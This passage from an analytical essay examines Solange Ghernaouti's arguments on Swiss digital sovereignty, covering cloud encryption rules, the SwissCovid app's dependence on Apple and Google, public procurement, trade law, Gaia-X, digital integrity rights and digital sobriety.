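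In November 2025 privatim, the conference of Swiss data-protection commissioners, took up this idea. It resolved that public bodies should put sensitive data into international providers' online software only under conditions that include end-to-end encryption. Mondaq's *Cloud usage and digital sovereignty* notes that the resolution can be read as a de facto ban on hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, in public administration. An encryption rule can amount to a ban because most online software has to read data to work. A provider can store an encrypted file, but its computers must decrypt the file to search it, correct its spelling or let several people edit it together.

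Ghernaouti said in 2022 that a "trusted cloud" label does not protect even encrypted data from decryption by whoever controls the infrastructure, or by the state behind it. This warning is sound for services where the provider holds the keys. Briefly's *End-to-end encryption is next frontline in governments' data sovereignty war with hyperscalers* quotes an industry analyst, Sanchit Vir Gogia, making a similar point that data are no longer sovereign once a provider has any ability to decrypt them.

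Her warning goes too far if it also covers files that the customer encrypted before sending them, because control of the data centre does not break good encryption. An attacker would need the key, perhaps obtained through the software on the clinic's own computers, which is a real risk if the same company supplies both the software and the storage. The provider also sees metadata, such as file sizes and when staff open the files. So encryption works well for archives but much less well for everyday office work, where public bodies depend most on American services.

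Some Swiss buyers require more than encryption. In February 2026 the Federal Office of Public Health invited bids for SwissHDS, a health data infrastructure. According to Mondaq, the tender conditions exclude any component that depends technically or legally on a foreign jurisdiction, citing the CLOUD Act as an example. These requirements are close to what Ghernaouti had been asking for.

### SwissCovid, or privacy without public control

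SwissCovid, the contact-tracing app that Switzerland launched in June 2020, shows that protecting people's data and keeping public control of technology do not always go together, although the arguments so far suggest that they do.

The app kept no central record of who had met whom. Each phone broadcast a random-looking identifier over Bluetooth, changed it every 10 to 12 minutes, and stored the identifiers of phones nearby. Users who tested positive received a code that let them upload the keys used to generate their recent identifiers. Other phones downloaded these keys and checked for matches with the identifiers they had stored. The app warned anyone who had spent about 15 minutes within 1.5 metres of an infected user.

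The researchers who designed the underlying protocol, DP-3T, wanted to help contact tracing while minimising the risk that governments would gain new surveillance powers. According to C4DT's *The SwissCovid App*, they lobbied Apple and Google to build the protocol into their phones. The two companies did so on their own terms, offering efficient Bluetooth access only to apps with a decentralised design. The BBC's *Coronavirus* reported criticism of their prescriptive approach.

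Vaudenay and Vuagnoux (2020), in *Analysis of SwissCovid*, found that Apple and Google controlled the essential part of the system. They thought this helped security but reduced transparency, flexibility and sovereignty. Serge Vaudenay's *The Dark Side of SwissCovid* (2020) explains that the companies' software generated the keys, broadcast and stored the identifiers, and looked for matches, while the Swiss app mostly passed information along and decided when to send a warning. Vaudenay argued that people using a centralised system have to trust a democratic state with the data, whereas SwissCovid users had to trust two businesses.

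In the title of her June 2020 blog post, "SwissCovid ou GAFAMCovid ?", Ghernaouti questioned who owned the app. Cellier and Ghernaouti (2021) developed the argument in *SwissCovid, un dispositif médical ?*, an article for the Swiss law journal *Jusletter*. They argued that trust in the system seemed impossible to build because Apple and Google developed and managed the core code, and independent bodies could not evaluate it. They also doubted the privacy protection, because anyone could keep a spare phone near one particular person, and an alert on that phone would reveal that the person had tested positive. They added that several organisations shared control of the encryption, so users had little assurance that their data stayed confidential.

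Ubique, the Swiss company that built the app, saw the relationship with Apple and Google differently. It said it worked with them "at eye level" and gave them feedback that they could incorporate directly. This gave Ubique influence but not control, since the companies could have ignored its advice. A stronger defence is that Apple and Google already supplied the phones' operating systems, so anyone carrying such a phone was trusting them before the pandemic. *The Dark Side of SwissCovid* disputes part of this, pointing out that on Android the tracing software belonged to a removable package and that an earlier version of SwissCovid ran without it. Vaudenay warned that the companies might exploit the stored contacts for advertising, but he had no evidence that they did.

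What happened to the law is the best evidence for Ghernaouti's argument about self-government. On 19 June 2020, parliament required public source code for every component of the system. Five days later, the government issued an ordinance exempting the Apple and Google software, which performed most of the system's functions. In July the companies released some code, but outsiders could not run it. Still, the Swiss government wrote the exemption itself. It could have enforced the law and accepted an app that drained batteries, or no app at all.

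The public health benefit was small. Vaudenay estimated the chance that the app would detect an infectious contact by multiplying two proportions:

chance of detection = (infected people who report through the app ÷ all diagnosed cases) × (app users ÷ population)

In one week of July 2020, 72 of 599 diagnosed people entered a code, and about 1 million of 8 million residents used the app. Because both people in an encounter need the app, it could detect only about 1.5% of encounters with diagnosed people (12% × 12.5%), even with perfect Bluetooth measurements. After a year of use, *SwissCovid in the Perspective of Its Goals*, also by Vaudenay and Vuagnoux, put peak active use at about 22% of the population and estimated that the app may have discovered about 1% of cases. The app generated 5% of quarantines, but much less than 2% of its alerts may have been useful. They also concluded that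 the app strengthened the monopoly of Apple and Google.

The same figures suggest that SwissCovid was not a case of capture under terms that people had to accept. Use was voluntary, and even at its peak more than three-quarters of the population did not use the app. It was easier for individuals to refuse the app than for the Swiss state to change the software it relied on.

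## The public rules and civic habits she recommends

Ghernaouti mostly wants governments to act. In a March 2022 interview with Infomaniak, she asked for fairer tenders, less public-sector buying from Big Tech companies, conditions on public funding and stronger digital rights. In two 2021 essays, she had argued for restraint in using digital technology. She gives no budget or timetable, and she rarely says which part of her argument each remedy addresses, so the links drawn between them here are partly a reconstruction.

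Her remedies would give customers alternatives to the big technology companies. In the interview, the essays and her 2023 slides, she does not call for breaking those companies up. Switzerland could not break up American companies, and a breakup would address only half of her complaint. Several smaller American cloud companies would have less power over prices, but American courts could still order each of them to hand over data.

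### Tenders and public money

Fairer tenders would address lock-in before it begins. Ghernaouti wants public buyers to define their needs clearly and keep their requirements proportionate, so that local firms can compete. Suppose a canton wants email for 5,000 employees. If it requires data centres on three continents, no Lausanne company can bid, although several could provide the same service from two Swiss sites far enough apart that one flood would not disable both.

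She also wants the public sector to set an example by avoiding the tech giants, above all in health, education and defence. This would keep essential functions under public control. Spending the money with local firms would also weaken the cycle in which the giants use money from locked-in customers to build the next service that locks them in. She told Infomaniak that if people want local firms to survive, they have to give them work.

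Ghernaouti thinks public funding for education, research and start-ups should go primarily to organisations committed to the country's digital sovereignty, with checks on how they spend it. She suggests that a start-up might have to repay public money if a non-European multinational buys it, but she gives no figures, and the effect would depend heavily on the amount. If a start-up has received 2 million francs in grants and an American company offers 40 million for it, repaying the grants would take 5% of the price. The sale would go ahead, and the public would recover its money but lose the engineers. A penalty big enough to stop the sale would also put off investors who hope to sell one day.

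Ghernaouti accepts partnerships between the state and private firms if both share the gains. She says the public side too often takes all the risks while the private side gets all the benefits. She doesn't explain how to divide the gains, but one practical way is to let the public reuse what it paid for. A Swiss law in force since January 2024 requires the federal government to publish the software it develops or commissions as open source. Another company can then take over the work, which makes the government less dependent on the original supplier.

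### Cost, quality and trade rules

Ghernaouti told Infomaniak that, with good investment, Swiss and European companies could build competitive, reliable systems "in a short space of time". Matthias Stürmer, who directs an institute for public-sector transformation at the Bern University of Applied Sciences, is a useful check on this claim because he shares most of her aims. In a June 2026 interview with kmu.admin.ch, *In IT, the state must lead by example*, he argued that the state should move first because it has more buying power than most private organisations. He said that Infomaniak, Phoenix and Proton already compare well with the tech giants in email, document sharing and cloud computing. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court has used the open-source programs Linux and LibreOffice for more than twenty years.

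But Stürmer also said that no Swiss company offers an integrated platform for every need, and that building one would cost billions of francs. Swiss companies also compete with three American companies that hold two thirds of the European cloud market, according to SKEMA Publika's *Souveraineté technologique et cyber* (2026). Ghernaouti's claim is therefore believable for email and file storage but not for everything Microsoft sells.

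According to Stürmer, the Swiss public sector has spent nearly 3 billion francs on proprietary software licences in ten years, or about 300 million a year. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein recently invested 9 million euros in moving to OpenDesk, an open-source office platform. These figures suggest that switching could save money, but they are not directly comparable, because the German figure covers one state's move and the Swiss one covers a whole country's public sector licences. A fair comparison would also include the salaries of the staff needed to run and maintain open-source software.

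*La Suisse digitale*, an April 2026 position paper from the business federation economiesuisse, makes the case against her approach. It argues that taxpayers lose if the state passes over the best technology at the best price, and that large providers can offer better security than many small local systems. Excluding leading foreign technology, it says, might increase the country's exposure to attacks. It adds that supposedly independent local products often rely on foreign components, so buyers may pay considerably more for limited independence.

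The federation accepts that worries about dependence and unequal power are legitimate, and it supports the Swiss Government Cloud that the federal government is developing. Elsewhere it would match the level of protection to the risk. A school, for example, could use a standard foreign product for timetables because a failure would do little harm. Ghernaouti, by contrast, singles out education as a field where the public sector should set an example by avoiding the tech giants.

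Trade law limits what she can ask for. economiesuisse insists that Switzerland follow the procurement rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Those rules bind Switzerland and the United States, and they generally forbid governments from treating a locally established supplier worse because it is foreign-owned. They allow exceptions, including for national security, public order and health. Switzerland could therefore defend a restriction on foreign-owned suppliers fairly easily for military systems and perhaps for some hospital records, but hardly for school email.

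A tender that described what the service must do would be safer than one that simply excluded American firms. *La souveraineté numérique*, a position paper from the Swiss digital-rights association Société Numérique (Sommer, Mandelz and colleagues, 2025), proposes criteria of this kind. The association wants local specialists to be able to run and adapt the country's key systems without foreign help if necessary. It doesn't require all of the infrastructure to be in Switzerland, but it asks for access to source code, open and interchangeable components, and standard cloud environments that make it easier to change supplier. An American company that accepted those terms could still bid.

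These criteria are more precise than Ghernaouti's preference for local firms. A customer who holds the code and can move its data has some protection against any supplier that abuses its position, Swiss or foreign. A rule that shields Swiss providers from foreign competitors also gives them less reason to keep prices down, and Infomaniak, which published her proposals, would benefit from such a rule.

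Like Ghernaouti, Sommer and colleagues want economic support for companies that offer sovereign products. economiesuisse replies that the state is mainly a regulator and customer, and that subsidies to create local alternatives may end up supporting inefficient ones. It makes exceptions for basic research, training and market failures. Ghernaouti could argue that lock-in is a market failure, since it can keep customers from moving to a better or cheaper supplier. That would justify helping customers with the cost of switching more clearly than permanently subsidizing their new supplier.

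### What the federal government decided in 2025

In its report of 26 November 2025, the Conseil fédéral, Switzerland's federal government, defined digital sovereignty narrowly, as having the control and capacity to act needed to carry out public tasks. By this measure, it found that federal offices know which digital resources they use and how important those resources are. But the offices don't yet assess the legal and geopolitical risks systematically, and they lack adequate means to keep services available and data confidential.

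The government's diagnosis has much in common with Ghernaouti's, including the risks of lock-in and the reach of American law. The government also names sanctions as a risk, since a foreign state could forbid its technology companies to serve Switzerland. A provider might promise in a contract that a system will work 99.9% of the time, but the contract could not stop it from suspending the service.

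The government has chosen a more modest remedy than hers. It set up a working group from several departments to identify risks and propose technical and legal protections. The group reports every year and has a mandate until the end of 2027. One idea is to seek wider agreement that a state's immunity under international law also covers its digital documents. Federal offices still combine outside and internal cloud services, and can keep their most sensitive data in a private cloud run by the justice department.

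The Swiss government rejected full self-sufficiency as very expensive and unrealistic, because Switzerland has a small market, high wages and a lack of some raw materials that computers need, such as rare earths. This objection does not defeat Ghernaouti's proposals, because she wants Swiss and European suppliers rather than full self-sufficiency. But she still needs to decide which dependencies are acceptable. She names three priority sectors but does not rank the services within them.

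Nothing in the report shows that she influenced it. The four Swiss definitions it compares come from other organisations, and members of parliament had been asking about the independence of Swiss computing since at least 2013. The European Union has also taken up the subject. According to *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* (Buhler, 2026), the European Commission presented a "technological sovereignty package" in June 2026, a reminder of how long Europe had accepted its dependence on the United States.

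### Self-regulation, labels and Gaia-X

Better rules help only if someone independent enforces them. Ghernaouti told Infomaniak that under self-regulation, companies often write rules that suit them, approve them and promote them, with the blessing of some scientists and politicians. In her 2023 slides, she calls the demand for trust a distraction that lets the industry impose new uses faster than anyone can secure them.

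Her question about who controls the controller also applies to labels for "trusted" clouds. She says a label is at best like an insurance policy, which is reassuring but does not prevent an accident and may not cover it.

One label she cites is France's SecNumCloud, run by the national cybersecurity agency. The version published the same month as her interview limited foreign ownership, so a public label can test for some of what she wants. But in December 2025 the agency approved S3NS, which sells Google's cloud technology and is controlled by the French defence group Thales. This arrangement reduces American legal control but leaves customers dependent on American software. Ghernaouti would doubt it, because she thinks the software developer's nationality also matters.

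Her main example of rule-writing gone wrong is Gaia-X, a European project launched to connect many cloud services under common standards. In 2022 she worried about the pressure that Huawei, Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft were putting on its board. Scaleway, a French cloud company and one of the 22 founding members, had announced in November 2021 that it was withdrawing. Its chief executive, Yann Lechelle, complained of a "structural imbalance" in the working groups and feared that some decisions would serve already dominant companies.

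Scaleway competes with those companies, so its account is not neutral. Lechelle's statement also concerns the working groups, while Ghernaouti blames pressure on the board. The difference matters for reform because reserving board seats for European members, as Gaia-X did, does little good if the giants' engineers help draft the technical standards.

Gaia-X still exists, but it has not become a European rival to Amazon's cloud. In November 2025 the Conseil fédéral described it as a project for common standards, compatible systems and spaces for sharing data. Such standards may make it easier to leave a provider, but they don't create a company for customers to move to. EuroStack, a private European initiative, is now asking for a stronger industrial policy.

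Ghernaouti has doubts about certification but still sees a role for it. In *Le numérique doit réduire son empreinte environnementale*, an essay first published in February 2021, she suggested that Switzerland could become a world leader in evaluating and certifying sober, resilient digital technology (Ghernaouti, 2021). Her doubts are compatible with this suggestion if a public body does the certifying and publishes its methods, but she doesn't say who would do it.

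### Rights and the law

Ghernaouti's proposed rights apply more directly to individuals. Her 2022 list includes privacy, data protection, digital integrity, reputation, access to digital services, disconnection and freedom from computerised surveillance. Most of these would let people refuse to have their data collected or limit how others use it. The right to disconnect matters most to her argument that people can hardly live without the platforms, because it would require another way to do what people now do on them.

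The canton of Geneva has gone furthest towards this. In June 2023 about 94% of its voters approved a constitutional right to digital integrity, which includes protection from abusive data processing, security online, a right to be forgotten and a right to a life offline. If the canton moved a tax form online, for instance, a resident could invoke this right to ask for a paper version. The right is much less useful against Google, because cantonal rights mainly bind cantonal authorities and federal law governs how private companies handle data.

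Lawyers disagree about how much new law digital integrity requires. According to the LexTech Institute's *L'intégrité numérique*, civil law can protect personality through a new reading of existing rules, but criminal law needs changes. Legal scholars debated the subject at a 2020 conference in Neuchâtel, before Ghernaouti put the right to digital integrity on her list. There is no evidence that she inspired Geneva's vote.

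The EU's Digital Markets Act deals more directly with private power. Métille explains in du Pasquier's collection that the duties it places on gatekeepers are meant to prevent market abuses. Gatekeepers may not, for example, favour their own services in rankings or combine people's data across services without consent. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta 200 million euros for making users either pay or let it use their data for personalised advertising. The Commission's objection is close to Ghernaouti's complaint about terms that people cannot refuse.

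The act does less about public offices' dependence. When the Commission named the first six gatekeepers in 2023, it listed none of their cloud services. It did not begin investigating whether to include those of Amazon and Microsoft until November 2025. Switzerland is outside the EU, so Swiss users benefit only if a company extends its changes to them. For Ghernaouti, this is a reason to want sovereignty first. She told Infomaniak that only digital sovereignty can help define laws and ensure respect for them online.

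Sovereignty does not guarantee those rights. The Conseil fédéral notes that China used the idea to justify strict control of its digital space, and that Russia and Iran followed. A Swiss state that ran its own platforms could also watch its citizens more closely. The electronic identity card that Swiss voters narrowly approved in September 2025, after rejecting an earlier version run by private companies, is more encouraging. The state issues the card but must collect little data and may not store it all in one place. The right to freedom from surveillance that Ghernaouti advocates depends on such limits on government as much as on Swiss servers.

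### A treaty aimed at criminals

Ghernaouti's oldest legal proposal is a United Nations treaty. In *We need a Cyberspace Treaty*, Ghernaouti-Hélie (2010) argued that regional agreements could not deal with crimes that cross every border. She also warned about businesses that profit from personal data, and wrote that users of "free" services pay in kind. She said that no one should ever treat personal data as common merchandise.

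The draft treaty she wrote with the Norwegian judge Stein Schjolberg would have done little to limit the power of those businesses, though it would have helped against people who attack them. *A Global Treaty on Cybersecurity and Cybercrime* (Schjolberg and Ghernaouti-Hélie, 2011) begins with offences such as illegal access, interception, fraud and identity theft. Most apply only when someone acts intentionally and "without right". A thief who copies a customer database has no right to it, but a platform can point to the terms its users accepted.

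The United Nations adopted a convention against cybercrime in 2024. Schjolberg had sent the negotiators his own proposal in January 2023, but that does not show that the earlier draft influenced the convention. University of Navarra's *The UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) raises the concern that authoritarian states could enforce the convention at the expense of human rights. A treaty that helps police obtain data across borders can also help a government pursue its critics, so this remedy could increase the surveillance that Ghernaouti opposes.

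### Reasonable use

Ghernaouti also asks citizens to change their habits. In a May 2021 essay for CyberCercle, she complained that a war of ideas between supporters and opponents of all-digital life left no room for a middle way, which she called "numérisme raisonnable" (reasonable digitalism). People would keep useful technology and do without the rest. Less use would also mean less data for the platforms, although her case for restraint is mostly environmental. She estimated that the world produced about 50 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2020 and recycled only about a fifth of it.

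She recognizes that efficiency alone may not reduce consumption. If a video service cuts the electricity used per hour of viewing by 30% but people watch twice as much, total electricity use rises by 40% (0.7 × 2 = 1.4). She therefore recommends "digital sobriety" and the precautionary principle, which means guarding against serious harm before the evidence is complete. She doesn't say how much use is reasonable or how much evidence of harm should stop a new technology, so a family deciding whether to buy a connected speaker gets a general attitude from her but no specific rule.

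Writing about environmental damage, Ghernaouti said that suppliers' self-regulation and users' voluntary efforts might not bring enough change, because companies design products to be addictive and earn money from constant use. She wants the public sector to make people and businesses more aware of the alternatives. Awareness helps most when people have a real choice, so her advice to citizens depends on her advice to governments. Parents can delete their account with a platform they distrust, but they will soon need another one if their children's school sends its messages through that platform.
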